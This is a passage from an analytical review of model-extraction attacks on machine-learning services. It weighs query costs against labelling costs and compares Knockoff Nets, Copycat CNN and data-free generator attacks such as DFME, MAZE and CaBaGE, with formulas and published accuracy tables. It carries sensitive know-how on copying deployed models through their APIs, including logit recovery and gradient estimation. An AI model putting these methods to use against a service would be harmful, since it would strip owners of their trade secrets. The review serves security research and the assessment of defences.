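### When theft is cheaper than honest work

Whether theft pays a commercial attacker comes down to an inequality. Let *n* be the number of queries, *p* the price of each and *L* the cost of labelling data honestly. Theft pays if

attacker's data + *np* + attacker's training < developer's data + *L* + developer's training

If both have the same data and train the same network, those costs cancel, leaving *np* < *L*, or *p* < *L*/*n*.

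Shafran and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $2,400, based on Amazon's prices although their text names Google. An attack that uses 20 million generated queries is cheaper than labelling only if each query costs less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012. An attacker who queries with real examples, and so needs only 3,000 queries, can pay up to $2,400 / 3,000 = $0.80 for each.

In a worked example using the price list for AWS's *Amazon Rekognition*, an image-recognition service, the first million images cost $0.001 each and the next 1.5 million cost $0.0008 each, for a total of $2,200. The $200 left in the labelling budget would buy another 250,000 queries at the second rate, so the attacker would use up the budget before sending 14% of the 20 million queries. Sending the 3,000 real examples would cost $3.

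The conclusion about the larger attack depends on the price per query, however. At the $0.0001 per prediction that Tramèr and colleagues reported for Amazon in 2016, 20 million queries would cost $2,000, and theft would be slightly cheaper than the alternative. Some researchers who develop attacks without natural data accept the economic objection. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) notes that too many queries make an attack unprofitable, and tries to limit them for that reason.

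The $0.80 figure is too favourable to the attacker for a different reason. Labelling the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 for $2,400 works out at 4.8 cents per label. A developer with the same 3,000 images could have them labelled for $144, and would get an equally good model if true labels work as well as the victim's. The price per query should therefore be compared with the price per label, which puts the break-even point at 4.8 cents per query. At $0.001 per query, the attacker still saves $141.

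Even this calculation assumes that the victim will answer the attacker's queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, cite a survey of deployed AI systems in which most models could not be queried at all and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries, though unlimited access was the second most common answer. They calculate that data-free attacks use at least 100 queries for every image in the victim's training set, and conclude that these attacks do not seem to be a practical threat for complex tasks. They also consider the price of creating a model from scratch an open question, so the right-hand side of the inequality remains uncertain.

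### When labels are the expensive part

Labels are sometimes most of the cost of building a model, so an attacker who saves only the labels may still save most of the money. With CIFAR-10, for example, collecting the images costs almost nothing and training a small network on them is also cheap. To label 50,000 such images, an attacker paying $0.001 per query would spend $50 instead of $2,400. The argument that the attacker must bear the cost of data is therefore weakest on CIFAR-10, which supplies much of the evidence for it.

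Expert labels can cost far more. As an invented example, suppose a specialist charges $10 to diagnose a scan and a diagnostic service charges $1. Labelling 3,000 scans would cost $30,000 with the specialist and $3,000 with the service. The saving grows as expert fees rise, and the attacker doesn't have to find anyone qualified to give a diagnosis.

Medical scans are also much harder to obtain than everyday photographs. A reviewer for the medical-imaging conference MICCAI objected that a 2024 paper on copying medical models treated 5,000 as a limited number, when that is large for most datasets in the field. *DiMEx* (2026), a paper on extraction with image generators, describes dependence on suitable data as a severe limitation in medical imaging and finance. An outsider may therefore be unable to start. A rival clinic with years of undiagnosed scans already has the scarce data but lacks the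 expensive labels, so it would gain a great deal from access to a model that supplies them.

### Data against query strategy in later work

The claim that data matter more than strategy has held up fairly well. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues compared original images from CIFAR-10, related images from CINIC-10, and generated images, with the same budgets. The victim in the table below had 93.61% accuracy and returned only labels. All the substitutes were pretrained on ImageNet. The last column gives the best result from three methods of choosing or altering the generated queries.

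| Queries | Original images | Related images | Generated images | Generated images, best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31% | 71.32% | 66.06% | 68.30% |
| 5,000 | 89.11% | 82.19% | 69.44% | 74.34% |
| 10,000 | 92.01% | 84.83% | 73.72% | 78.51% |
| 20,000 | 93.35% | 87.32% | 76.31% | 78.91% |

Replacing generated images with original ones raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points. The best query strategy never added as many as five points, and some strategies made the substitute slightly worse. An attacker without real images to test on would also overestimate the substitute's accuracy. With 1,000 generated images, the substitute scored 94.58% on other generated images but only 66.06% on real ones.

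Yet the attacker may not need strictly in-distribution data. With 45,000 related images the substitute reached 89.43%, about the same as with 5,000 original ones. At $0.001 per query, the extra 40,000 queries would cost $40. However, CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10 images as well as ImageNet ones, so unless Oliynyk and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 images, the comparison overstates how well related data work.

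Pre-training also affects how accurate the substitute is. A smaller network that started from random weights reached only 72.28% accuracy with 5,000 original images, 17 points less than the pre-trained one. With 1,000 images the difference was 32 points. Some of this difference may be due to the architectures, but it is about as large as the effect of the data. Pre-training could be counted as part of the attacker's data, since the weights come from a vast collection of photographs. If so, Shafran and colleagues are right that data are important, but attackers can already download much of what matters.

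Work on other kinds of data also supports this view. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) attacked a classifier of molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. The copies got worse as the attacker moved from molecules in the victim's dataset to a similar collection and then to a more distant one. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a copy trained on mismatched queries reached 34.69% accuracy, against the victim's 85.72%, even though the attacker could learn from the victim's probabilities. The paper describes this as meaningful behaviour, but such a copy would be useless as a rival product.

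### What a victim supplies besides labels

The labelling-oracle argument is weakest when the victim's answers contain something that annotators cannot provide. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines use them to match questions to documents. OpenAI's model returns 3,072 numbers for each text, and Cohere's returns 1,024. No annotator could write such a list, so an honest developer has no true labels to buy instead.

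The attack was also cheap. Tamber and colleagues estimate that sending about 8.7 million texts to OpenAI's model cost $88, or roughly a thousandth of a cent per text. That is about a twelfth of the $0.00012 threshold, so theft can still be economic when it takes a very large number of queries.

But the attacker's data still influenced the outcome. All the texts came from MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages and search queries. The larger copies matched or nearly matched the victims on two tests that use the same collection. On a 100-point measure of how well a system ranks its first ten results, the copy of OpenAI's model scored 68.8 against the original's 71.7, and the copy of Cohere's scored 71.8 against 71.1. Averaged over 17 other search tasks, the copies fell almost six points short, scoring 46.7 against 52.5 for OpenAI's model and 47.1 against 52.8 for Cohere's.

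Tamber and colleagues also cite an embedding model that other researchers had built openly from the same small language model used for Tamber and colleagues' smaller copies. It scored 55.1 on a standard retrieval benchmark, where the commercial models scored 55.4 and 55.0. The other researchers had thus matched the commercial models without copying them, though this presumably cost much more than the theft, which cost at most $300.

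Some services return explanations, such as a map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. *I Stolenly Swear* reports that explanations produce better copies than probabilities do. In the molecule experiments, an attack that used explanations continued to outperform one that did not as the attacker's data became less suitable, and its advantage was largest when queries were few. Explanations from the victim model may therefore partly make up for poor data.

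True labels also cannot replace the victim's own behaviour when the attacker wants to use a substitute model for reconnaissance. Besides adversarial examples, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* mentions attempts to reconstruct the victim's training data. The value of such attacks depends little on the cost of labelling CIFAR-10. Substitutes learn a victim's mistakes poorly, but the success of Juuti and colleagues' adversarial traffic signs suggests that they can be dangerous anyway.

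More recent papers still describe the threat in broad terms. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), for example, states that query access alone is enough to approximate or partly reconstruct a model. Shafran and colleagues could accept this and still disagree about what counts as success, since the approximation may be worse than a model the attacker could have built alone, or cost more.

The cost inequality also measures only what the thief saves, and the owner may lose much more. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and that this protection ends once the secret is out. A thief who saved $141 on labels could still end the owner's exclusive use of the model.

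## The case that usable natural data are too common to withhold

Shafran and colleagues compare the attacker with a developer who has the same images and pays for true labels. The comparison works less well if the images are unrelated to the victim's task. Someone with a million photographs of furniture, dogs and mountains could label them all correctly and still not be able to train a classifier of 200 bird species. If that person can copy such a classifier by sending it those photographs, the victim has supplied much more than cheap labels, and withholding bird photographs would not have protected the classifier.

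### Fine-tuning on a public image collection

Orekondy and colleagues designed an attack for someone in roughly this position, which they call Knockoff Nets. The attacker does not know the victim's training data or architecture, or even what its classes mean. They send the victim a sample from a large public image collection and keep the probabilities it returns. They then take a network that has already been trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the new pairs. For each image, training minimises

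L = −Σ_k p_V(k) · log p_S(k)

where p_V(k) and p_S(k) are the probabilities that the victim and the substitute give to class k. The loss is smallest when the two lists of probabilities match.

Orekondy and colleagues built four ResNet-34 victims, all starting from ImageNet weights. They attacked each with 60,000 random images from ImageNet, and again with 60,000 from OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs. For comparison, they also trained substitutes on the victims' own training images, labelled with the victims' probabilities.

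| Victim's task | Its classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Substitute, victim's training images | Substitute, ImageNet | Substitute, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 73.6% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |

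The attacks with public images retained between 81% and 96% of the victims' accuracy, and the choice of collection made little difference. The clearest evidence is the bird result, where about 6,000 photographs from the victim's own training set produced a substitute only 2.3 points better than 60,000 ImageNet pictures did. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of image-recognition services at $1 to $2 per thousand queries, so the extra 54,000 queries would cost about $54 to $108.

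The 1% overlap understates how similar the bird task is to ImageNet, because it includes only ImageNet categories that match one of the victim's species or are a type of it. It excludes ImageNet's general hummingbird category, although the victim distinguishes three species of hummingbird. The attacker therefore had plenty of bird pictures, though few showed the victim's species.

Even so, the substitutes could recognise things that the attacker had no pictures of. The object classifier has a class for the cartoon character Homer Simpson, and Orekondy and colleagues report that the substitute classified 92% of that class correctly without training on any pictures of him. It had learned the class from pictures of other things that the victim had given some probability of being Homer Simpson.

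### Choosing images by the victim's answers

A random sample may include many pictures that reveal little about the victim's task. Orekondy and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive strategy that uses the category names attached to the public images. The attacker samples from many categories and gradually favours those whose images earn the highest rewards. One reward is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, since a large gap may mean that the image resembles the training data. A second is higher when the victim's answers across images are spread over many classes, and a third is higher when the substitute's output still differs from the victim's.

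With ImageNet pictures, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points for objects, 1.7 for birds and 3.4 for indoor scenes, but lowered it by 3.1 for eye disease. The eye-disease classifier gave confident answers to any image, so its confidence was a poor guide to which images were useful.

The strategy helped much more when the attacker's pool of 2.2 million images included the victims' training sets. The bird substitute then reached 68.3% after 10,000 queries, whereas random selection needed 60,000. The strategy selected the victim's own photographs first, then images of related animals once those ran out. This supports Shafran and colleagues' view that in-distribution data are more useful per query.

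### Replication, and what happens with labels only

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each category. They tested three of the original tasks, plus traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Again, all the victims and substitutes started from ImageNet weights. The substitutes retained 97% of the victim's accuracy for both general objects and traffic signs, 93% for CIFAR-10, 91% for birds and 75% for retinal scans.

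They also tested labels-only access. Their paper and their slides on the same work give different results, so the table shows both.

| Victim's task | Victim | Substitute, probabilities | Substitute, labels only (paper) | Substitute, labels only (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 74.6% | 72.2% | 41.9% | 57.2% |
| 200 bird species | 77.2% | 70.9% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
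| 10 classes of CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 53.6% | 84.4% |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 54.7% | 53.5% |

Both versions show large losses for the two victims with at least 200 classes and small ones for traffic signs and retinal scans. Atli and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, because a single label leaves out more when there are more classes. The size of the loss is less certain. In the paper's labels-only test, the CIFAR-10 substitute used for comparison reached only 71.1% with probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues list 88.2% with probabilities and 53.6% with labels for this attack, so they seem to have combined two different experiments. With labels alone, the CIFAR-10 substitute lost about 17 points in the paper and 4 in the slides, rather than the 35 their figures imply.

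More queries may compensate for a victim that returns only labels, without probabilities. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) extended an attack they had first published before Knockoff Nets. They merged ImageNet with COCO, another public photograph collection, discarded the original labels and sent all 3,088,392 images to each of seven victims, which returned only labels. They then repeated or removed images until every class had the same number, and trained a copy of each victim. The copies retained between 96.7% and 100% of the victims' accuracy. The lowest figure was for a classifier of 101 human actions, while the copy of a handwritten-digit classifier retained 99.6%.

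Correia-Silva and colleagues also trained substitutes on smaller sets of related images, again labelled by the victim. For traffic signs, a substitute trained on 30,000 related images reached 84.2% of the victim's accuracy, while one trained on the three million mostly unrelated images matched the victim. Adding the related images to the large collection raised the substitutes' average over the seven tasks only from 98.8% to 99.0% of the victim's accuracy. Withholding related data therefore gains the owner almost nothing when an attacker already has that many photographs.

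Some of these tasks overlap with the data described as unrelated to them. ImageNet and COCO contain many images of people, vehicles and street scenes, which an attacker could use to extract classifiers of pedestrians or everyday objects. The handwritten digits are a cleaner test of extraction with unrelated data.

The large collection was also more than most attacks needed. For most tasks accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 images, though copying the classifier of human actions took about a million. A million queries to Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service, cost about $1,000 and produced a copy with 90.3% of the original's accuracy. Correia-Silva and colleagues estimate that labelling a comparable training set would cost $1,900, so the attack saved only about $900.

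### Why unrelated images carry information

An idealised calculation helps explain these results. Suppose the victim turns an image x into a list h(x) of *d* numbers, called features, which record things like textures and shapes. It then gives each class k a score w_k · h(x) + b_k and converts the scores to probabilities. For any two classes i and j,

log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j) · h(x) + (b_i − b_j)

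If the attacker's network computes the same features, the only unknowns are the weights and constants in the last step. Comparing every other class with one reference class leaves *d* + 1 unknowns per comparison, where *d* is the number of features, and each query gives one linear equation for each comparison. ResNet-34 has 512 features, so 513 images with sufficiently varied features would be enough in principle, whatever the images showed. Tramèr and colleagues used the same algebra to copy logistic regression with random inputs, but here the pre-trained network also handles the difficult step of turning pictures into features.

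Real victims do not fit this description exactly, because fine-tuning changes their features as well as the last step. That may be why attacks need tens of thousands of images instead of hundreds. But the calculation shows why probabilities are so useful, since a label identifies only the highest score and gives no equation. The calculation also suggests that the variety of the images matters more than their subject. When Atli and colleagues attacked their other four victims with retinal scans, the substitutes reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. Retinal scans look much alike, so they probably leave most of the unknowns undetermined.

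How well the attacker's images cover the victim's classes also matters. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled few of the 100,000 ImageNet pictures "horse", and the substitute got 79% of horses right against the victim's 96%. Atli and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add images for classes with too few. Random pixels did worse, since when Correia-Silva and colleagues sent three million images of them, the victim assigned none to some classes.

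As a visual explanation, Correia-Silva and colleagues plotted the victim's internal features for real training images and for unrelated images with the same labels, and found that the two kinds lay close together. This is weak evidence, because they chose the unrelated images by taking the nearest neighbours of the real ones. The plot shows that some unrelated images land near the real ones, but not how many do.

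### How much depends on shared pre-training

If the attack works because victim and substitute have similar features, it should do worse against a victim trained from scratch. Atli and colleagues tested this on a five-layer traffic-sign classifier and a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, both designs that Juuti and colleagues had used. The traffic-sign substitute reached 54.5% accuracy, or 0.59 of its victim's 91.5%, and the CIFAR-10 substitute reached 61.4%, or 0.73 of its victim's 84.5%.

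A difference in architecture does not seem to be the main reason. When the victim was a pre-trained ResNet-34 and the attacker used a pre-trained VGG-16, accuracy fell by only about five points on both tasks. However, the victims trained from scratch were also much smaller and were trained with a different procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

*Copycat CNN* suggests that shared pre-training is not essential. Correia-Silva and colleagues describe their networks as starting from random weights, yet their copies performed almost as well as the victims, even with labels only. They did have advantages over Atli and colleagues' attacker, since they used the victim's architecture, balanced the classes and sent up to 30 times as many images. When they copied the victims into AlexNet, a smaller and older design, the copies retained between 78% and 99% of the victims'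 accuracy. Pre-training may therefore reduce the number of queries needed, much as seed data do, without being necessary.

An owner could try to exploit this by training from scratch, but the resulting model would probably be less accurate. Atli and colleagues' own victim models were 6.6 points less accurate on traffic signs and 10.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the pre-trained ones, though they were also smaller, which may explain some of the gap.

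### Whether attackers can get suitable data anyway

Orekondy and colleagues argue that unrelated images are good enough. Atli and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on this. They say that a realistic attacker often knows what the victim model is for and can collect suitable images. Search engines, public research datasets and commercial data vendors offer large amounts of unlabelled data "from any domain", so it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker lacks natural data. Such an attacker can copy the model more accurately and is harder to detect, because the queries look like those of an ordinary customer.

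Orekondy and colleagues' attack on a commercial service supports this argument better than their own, because it shows that related images of faces are easy to find, not that any image will do. The service describes faces and returns nothing useful for pictures without one, so unrelated images would have wasted queries. They used two collections of face photographs, with 220,000 and 98,000 images. The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy on test images labelled by the service and checked by hand. The copy that cost $30 came from this attack.

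*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* shares four of its five authors (Szyller, Juuti, Marchal and Asokan) with the earlier *PRADA*, which advised owners to limit access to natural seeds where possible. The attacker in *PRADA* generates more queries from a few suitable seeds and trains a small network from scratch, while the attacker in the later paper has many unrelated images and a pre-trained network.

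Both papers test traffic-sign classifiers, and the results suggest how far their conclusions conflict. Juuti and colleagues' best attack on a five-layer victim reached 62.5% agreement using 430 sign photographs and their synthetic variants. Atli and colleagues used 100,000 unrelated photographs against a victim of the same design, and their substitute reached 54.5% accuracy. Agreement and accuracy are different measures, and the attacker in *PRADA* knew the architecture, but these results give no evidence that unrelated photographs made the seed photographs unnecessary. Against the pre-trained victim, however, unrelated photographs produced a substitute with 94.8% accuracy. The earlier advice therefore remains plausible for small models trained from scratch, provided the owner can keep the seed photographs scarce.

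Atli and colleagues assert, without measuring it, that model owners cannot keep usable natural data from attackers. The vendors they name are Quandl, DataSift and Acxiom, which are known for financial, social-media and consumer data. An attacker who needs photographs of an unusual industrial defect would get little help from any of them. The argument is convincing for faces, birds, food and road signs, but the evidence does not support extending it to "any domain".

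Later papers have adopted much of this view of the attacker. For example, the defence paper *D-ADD* (2025) assumes that attackers have little or none of the victim's training data and query with surrogate or generated images instead.

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes Knockoff Nets as easy to carry out and notes that it needs thousands of queries, whereas attacks with generated images need millions. But the name of the attack does not always indicate what data the attacker had. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), the attacker runs Knockoff Nets with a reserved fifth of the dataset that supplied the victim's training data, so the results concern in-distribution data, not unrelated images.

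### The retinal scans

The eye-disease classifier is the hardest test of the claim that everyday photographs are enough, since none of its classes appear in ImageNet or OpenImages. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiment, the substitute scored 47.7%, which is 82% of the victim's 58.1%. The test set had 200 scans for each of the five grades, so guessing would score 20%. A fairer measure is therefore the improvement over guessing, and the substitute retained 73% of the victim's.

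Using ImageNet pictures instead of the victim's own scans accounted for 6.6 points of the 10.4-point shortfall, since a substitute trained on those scans still reached only 54.3%. The attacker could evidently learn a good deal about how the victim grades retinas from everyday photographs, which is surprising because they contain no retinas.

Atli and colleagues' replication was less favourable to the attacker. Their victim's accuracy was 71.1%, 13 points higher than the original victim's, but their substitute's was 53.5%, only about six points higher than the original substitute's. They attribute the difference from the original result to the different answers that the two victims gave. The experiments also used different numbers of scans and different test sets, so the comparison calls for caution. Still, this result would be expected if the more accurate victim relied on fine details, such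 as small lesions, that rarely have counterparts in everyday photographs. A substitute that misgrades nearly half of all scans would be a poor rival to the victim, whatever share of the victim's accuracy it retained.

However, an attacker would not have to rely on everyday photographs. The scans came from a public competition that released about 35,000 of them, so an attacker could download related images. This supports Atli and colleagues' argument about availability, but it also shows a bias in the evidence. Researchers can run these experiments only on tasks for which they can get data, and they mostly use public datasets. The results therefore probably leave out models built on data that outsiders cannot get, which are the models that withholding data is most likely to protect.

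## The case that queries can be generated without natural data

Truong and colleagues start from the observation that the most valuable models are built on data that outsiders cannot get. Withholding that data would protect those models from an attack that needs similar images, so their attack, DFME, collects no images and instead trains a second network to generate the queries.

If model extraction generally works with queries generated without natural data, keeping that data scarce cannot stop an attacker and can only increase the number of queries they need. Whether withholding data is worthwhile then depends on the size of that increase.

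### Two networks with opposite aims

The second network is a generator. It takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z) of the size the victim accepts. The attacker sends this image to the victim V and also runs it through the substitute S. A loss L measures how far the two answers differ. Training pushes the substitute to make L small and the generator to make it large:

min_S max_G E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

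Here E_z is the average over random lists z. The substitute learns little from a query on which it already agrees with the victim, so the generator learns to produce queries on which they disagree. Once the substitute matches the victim on those, the generator has to find others.

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a standard way of producing realistic images. But a GAN is trained to imitate a fixed collection of real pictures, whereas nothing in this objective rewards realism. Kariyappa and colleagues developed a similar attack, MAZE, at about the same time, and its images don't even clearly separate foreground from background. They also started the substitute from random weights, so it had no pre-training on natural images, unlike the substitute in Knockoff Nets.

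The choice of L turns out to matter a great deal. Work on copying one network into another had mostly used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for each class i:

L_KL = Σ_i V_i · log(V_i / S_i)

Suppose there are two classes and the victim assigns the first a probability of 0.7. If the substitute assigns it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.022. If the substitute assigns it 0.69, the gap in probability is ten times smaller, but the divergence is about ninety times smaller, at 0.00024. The loss flattens out near agreement, so as the substitute improves, the generator gets less and less guidance about which image to produce next.

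Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities:

L_1 = Σ_i |v_i − s_i|

The slope of this loss does not shrink as the substitute's outputs approach the victim's. A service normally returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. The victim's logits average almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, this loss produced a substitute with 88.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the KL divergence. Omitting the mean subtraction reduced accuracy to 73.2%.

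### Estimating a gradient from answers

To improve the generator, the attacker must know how a change to each pixel would change the loss. The answer depends partly on the victim's weights, which are hidden. Both attacks therefore estimate it by making small changes to the image and observing the effect:

gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ_i d · [ L(x + εu_i) − L(x) ] / ε · u_i

Each u_i is a random direction of length 1, ε is a small step such as 0.001, m is the number of directions tried, and d is the number of values in the image, which is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A step that raises the loss moves the estimate towards that direction, and a step that lowers it moves the estimate the opposite way. Because the attacker knows the generator's weights, they can then use ordinary calculus to carry the estimate back through the generator. Estimating the effect of every generator weight directly would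 involve millions of unknowns instead of 3,072.

Each estimate takes m + 1 queries per image. Both attacks train the generator once and the substitute five times in each round, so the share of queries that trains the substitute is

5 / (5 + m + 1)

The share of queries that train the substitute directly is 71% with one direction and 31% with ten. MAZE uses ten directions and batches of 128 images. Each round takes 2,048 queries, of which only 640 train the substitute directly.

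Truong and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries when they estimated the gradient from a single random direction, and needed 20 million with ten directions. A single random direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the estimate is poor, but it always has a positive component along the true gradient. When they reversed the estimate at random half of the time, accuracy never rose above 20%. Kariyappa and colleagues found one direction too few for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so the best number of directions probably depends on other choices, perhaps including the loss.

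Giving the attacker the victim's true gradient instead of an estimate raised accuracy by 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets, but made a negligible difference at 30 million queries. An attacker who cannot see the gradient can apparently compensate with more queries.

### Results on house numbers, small photographs and traffic signs

DFME used 2 million queries to train a substitute that classified house numbers from SVHN with 95.2% accuracy, which is 0.99 of the victim's 96.2%. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 88.1% after 20 million queries, or 0.92 of the victim's 95.5%. Another 10 million queries raised its accuracy only to 89.9%.

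The house-number result is less impressive than it looks, since even random images can produce a fairly accurate copy of such a victim. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of the value of natural data. There, the generator did much better than the photographs of house numbers that Truong and colleagues had tried, but about five points worse than the well-matched photographs from CIFAR-100. An owner who kept the well-matched photographs from this attacker would have lowered the copy's accuracy by those five points and made the attacker pay for 20 million queries.

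MAZE reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, against a weaker victim with 92.3%. It uses the KL divergence and adds experience replay, which retrains the substitute on stored queries and answers so that it does not forget them. Replay needs no new queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. However, Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 result. Their own version of MAZE reached at most 45.6%, and they report that MAZE's developers declined to share their code. The published figure may be right, but it deserves less weight than one that others have reproduced.

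MAZE's copy of a traffic-sign classifier is the most direct challenge to the claim that attackers need seeds, but it took about 270 times as many queries as Juuti and colleagues allowed their attackers. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded the generator for imitating 100 real training images. It reached 90% of the traffic-sign victim's accuracy after 1.25 million queries, while MAZE needed 30 million. On CIFAR-10, the same number of images reduced the queries needed from 30 million to 10 million. These results suggest that an attacker can manage without seeds, but that having a few eliminates most of the queries.

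### Labels-only access and smaller budgets

Gradient estimation fails when the victim returns only its top label. A tiny change to an image almost never changes the label, so the measured difference is nearly always zero. One earlier labels-only method avoided this problem by searching for the class boundaries around each image. It reached 50.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 4 billion queries, according to *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022).

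Their own attack, DFMS-HL, uses the substitute's gradient in place of the victim's. The attacker can compute this exactly without any queries, and it becomes a better stand-in as the substitute improves. The generator no longer seeks disagreement. It learns to produce images that resemble a starting collection and that the substitute spreads evenly over the classes. For the second aim, it minimises

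L_div = Σ_j α_j · log α_j

where α_j is the average probability that the substitute gives to class j over a batch of images. The sum is smallest when all the averages are equal. This term, which guards against the uneven class coverage seen with noise queries, added about six points of accuracy.

The starting collection can itself contain natural data. When Sanyal and colleagues used photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 92.1% with 8 million queries. It reached 85.5% with only ten such classes, and 84.5% with 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles and ellipses on plain backgrounds. Photographs of faces or house numbers did about as well as the drawn shapes. Natural images therefore helped the generator only when they were varied and fairly similar to the victim's images.

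*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that an attack using even drawn shapes is not truly data-free. That is fair as a point of definition, but it makes no difference to a model's owner, who cannot stop an attacker from drawing shapes.

DisGUIDE, which Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues published in 2023, goes back to a generator that starts from random weights. It trains two substitutes and rewards the generator for images on which they differ. If the substitutes give different answers, at least one must disagree with the victim, so the image is worth a query. The attacker can find these images without querying the victim, because it owns both substitutes.

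In *IDEAL*, Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) aim for much smaller query budgets. They train the generator to make images that the current substitute confidently assigns to a chosen class, restart the generator from scratch each round so that it does not keep producing similar images, and query the victim once per image. They report 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250,000 queries, and over 98% on a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft Azure with 10,000.

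These figures are weaker evidence for data-free extraction than they appear, because they understate the number of queries. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CaBaGE*, examined the published code and found that it sends the victim several altered versions of each image and counts them as one query. The true number was twice the stated one for most datasets and 162 times for CIFAR, which would turn 250,000 queries into about 40 million. When they removed the altered versions to keep the method within its stated budget, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 20.4%, compared with 10% for guessing.

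CaBaGE extends DisGUIDE. It uses eight generators so that a mistake in one does not spoil all the data. The generators produce 1,000 candidate images, and the attacker sends the victim 250 of them, chosen to cover the classes evenly and to make the substitute models disagree most. A memory of past queries keeps the classes balanced and favours examples that are hard for the substitutes. In the labels-only tests, the attacker does not know how many classes the victim has and adds each class when the victim first returns it.

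The table gives the reported results on CIFAR-10. The victims were not identical, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Attack | Victim returns | Generator starts from | Queries | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | Probabilities | Random weights | 30 million | 89.9% |
| DFME | Probabilities | Random weights | 20 million | 88.1% |
| DisGUIDE | Probabilities | Random weights | 20 million | 94.0% |
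| CaBaGE | Probabilities | Random weights | 20 million | 94.4% |
| DFMS-HL | Label | Unrelated photographs, 40 classes | 8 million | 92.1% |
| DFMS-HL | Label | Drawn shapes | 8 million | 84.5% |
| DisGUIDE | Label | Random weights | 8 million | 87.9% |
| CaBaGE | Label | Random weights | 8 million | 89.3% |
| IDEAL, as published | Label | Random weights | 250,000 | 68.8% |
| IDEAL, recounted | Label | Random weights | 250,000 | 20.4% |
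| CaBaGE | Label | Random weights | 250,000 | 26.0% |

Attacks that use no natural data have improved. An attacker with no images who can make 20 million queries and see the model's output probabilities now does slightly better than the one who sent CIFAR-100 photographs in Truong and colleagues' experiment. Attacks with few queries have improved much less, and even the best method still produces a useless copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

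For handwritten digits, however, seeds have lost much of their value. CaBaGE copied one digit classifier to 94.5% accuracy with 25,000 queries, using only the labels the victim returned. But the same query budget gave only 57.1% when both the victim and the substitute had a simpler network design.

### Choosing a copy without real images

An attacker who relies on a generator, like one who sends noise, has no real images to test the substitute on. The lack of test images matters more because the substitute does not improve steadily. Each time the generator changes, the substitute trains on a different kind of image and may lose some of what it had learned. When *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the substitute had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without test images could have stopped at the lower accuracy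 without knowing it.

The paper's remedy, MetaDFME, trains a generator to adapt to the current substitutes in only a few steps, so that its images change less from round to round. In the last quarter of the attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 83.0% and varied little. This eases the problem of deciding when to stop, but the attacker still has to choose learning rates and other settings without data to check them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their query budgets do not include tuning and that accuracy can be sensitive to it. Rosenthal and colleagues think attackers will need a way to check such settings without data before these attacks work in the real world.

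The reruns were also less successful than the original experiments. DFME reached 59.1% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, 29 points below its published result with 20 million, and DisGUIDE reached 81.8% with 10 million. One reason may be that the original DisGUIDE experiments rescaled the victim's training images to between −1 and 1, the range of the generator's output, and the reruns did not. An outsider would rarely know the input range a hidden model uses internally, though this may matter less for a commercial service, which presumably accepts ordinary image files and converts them itself. Still, the gap suggests that published accuracies depend on the attacker getting many small choices right.

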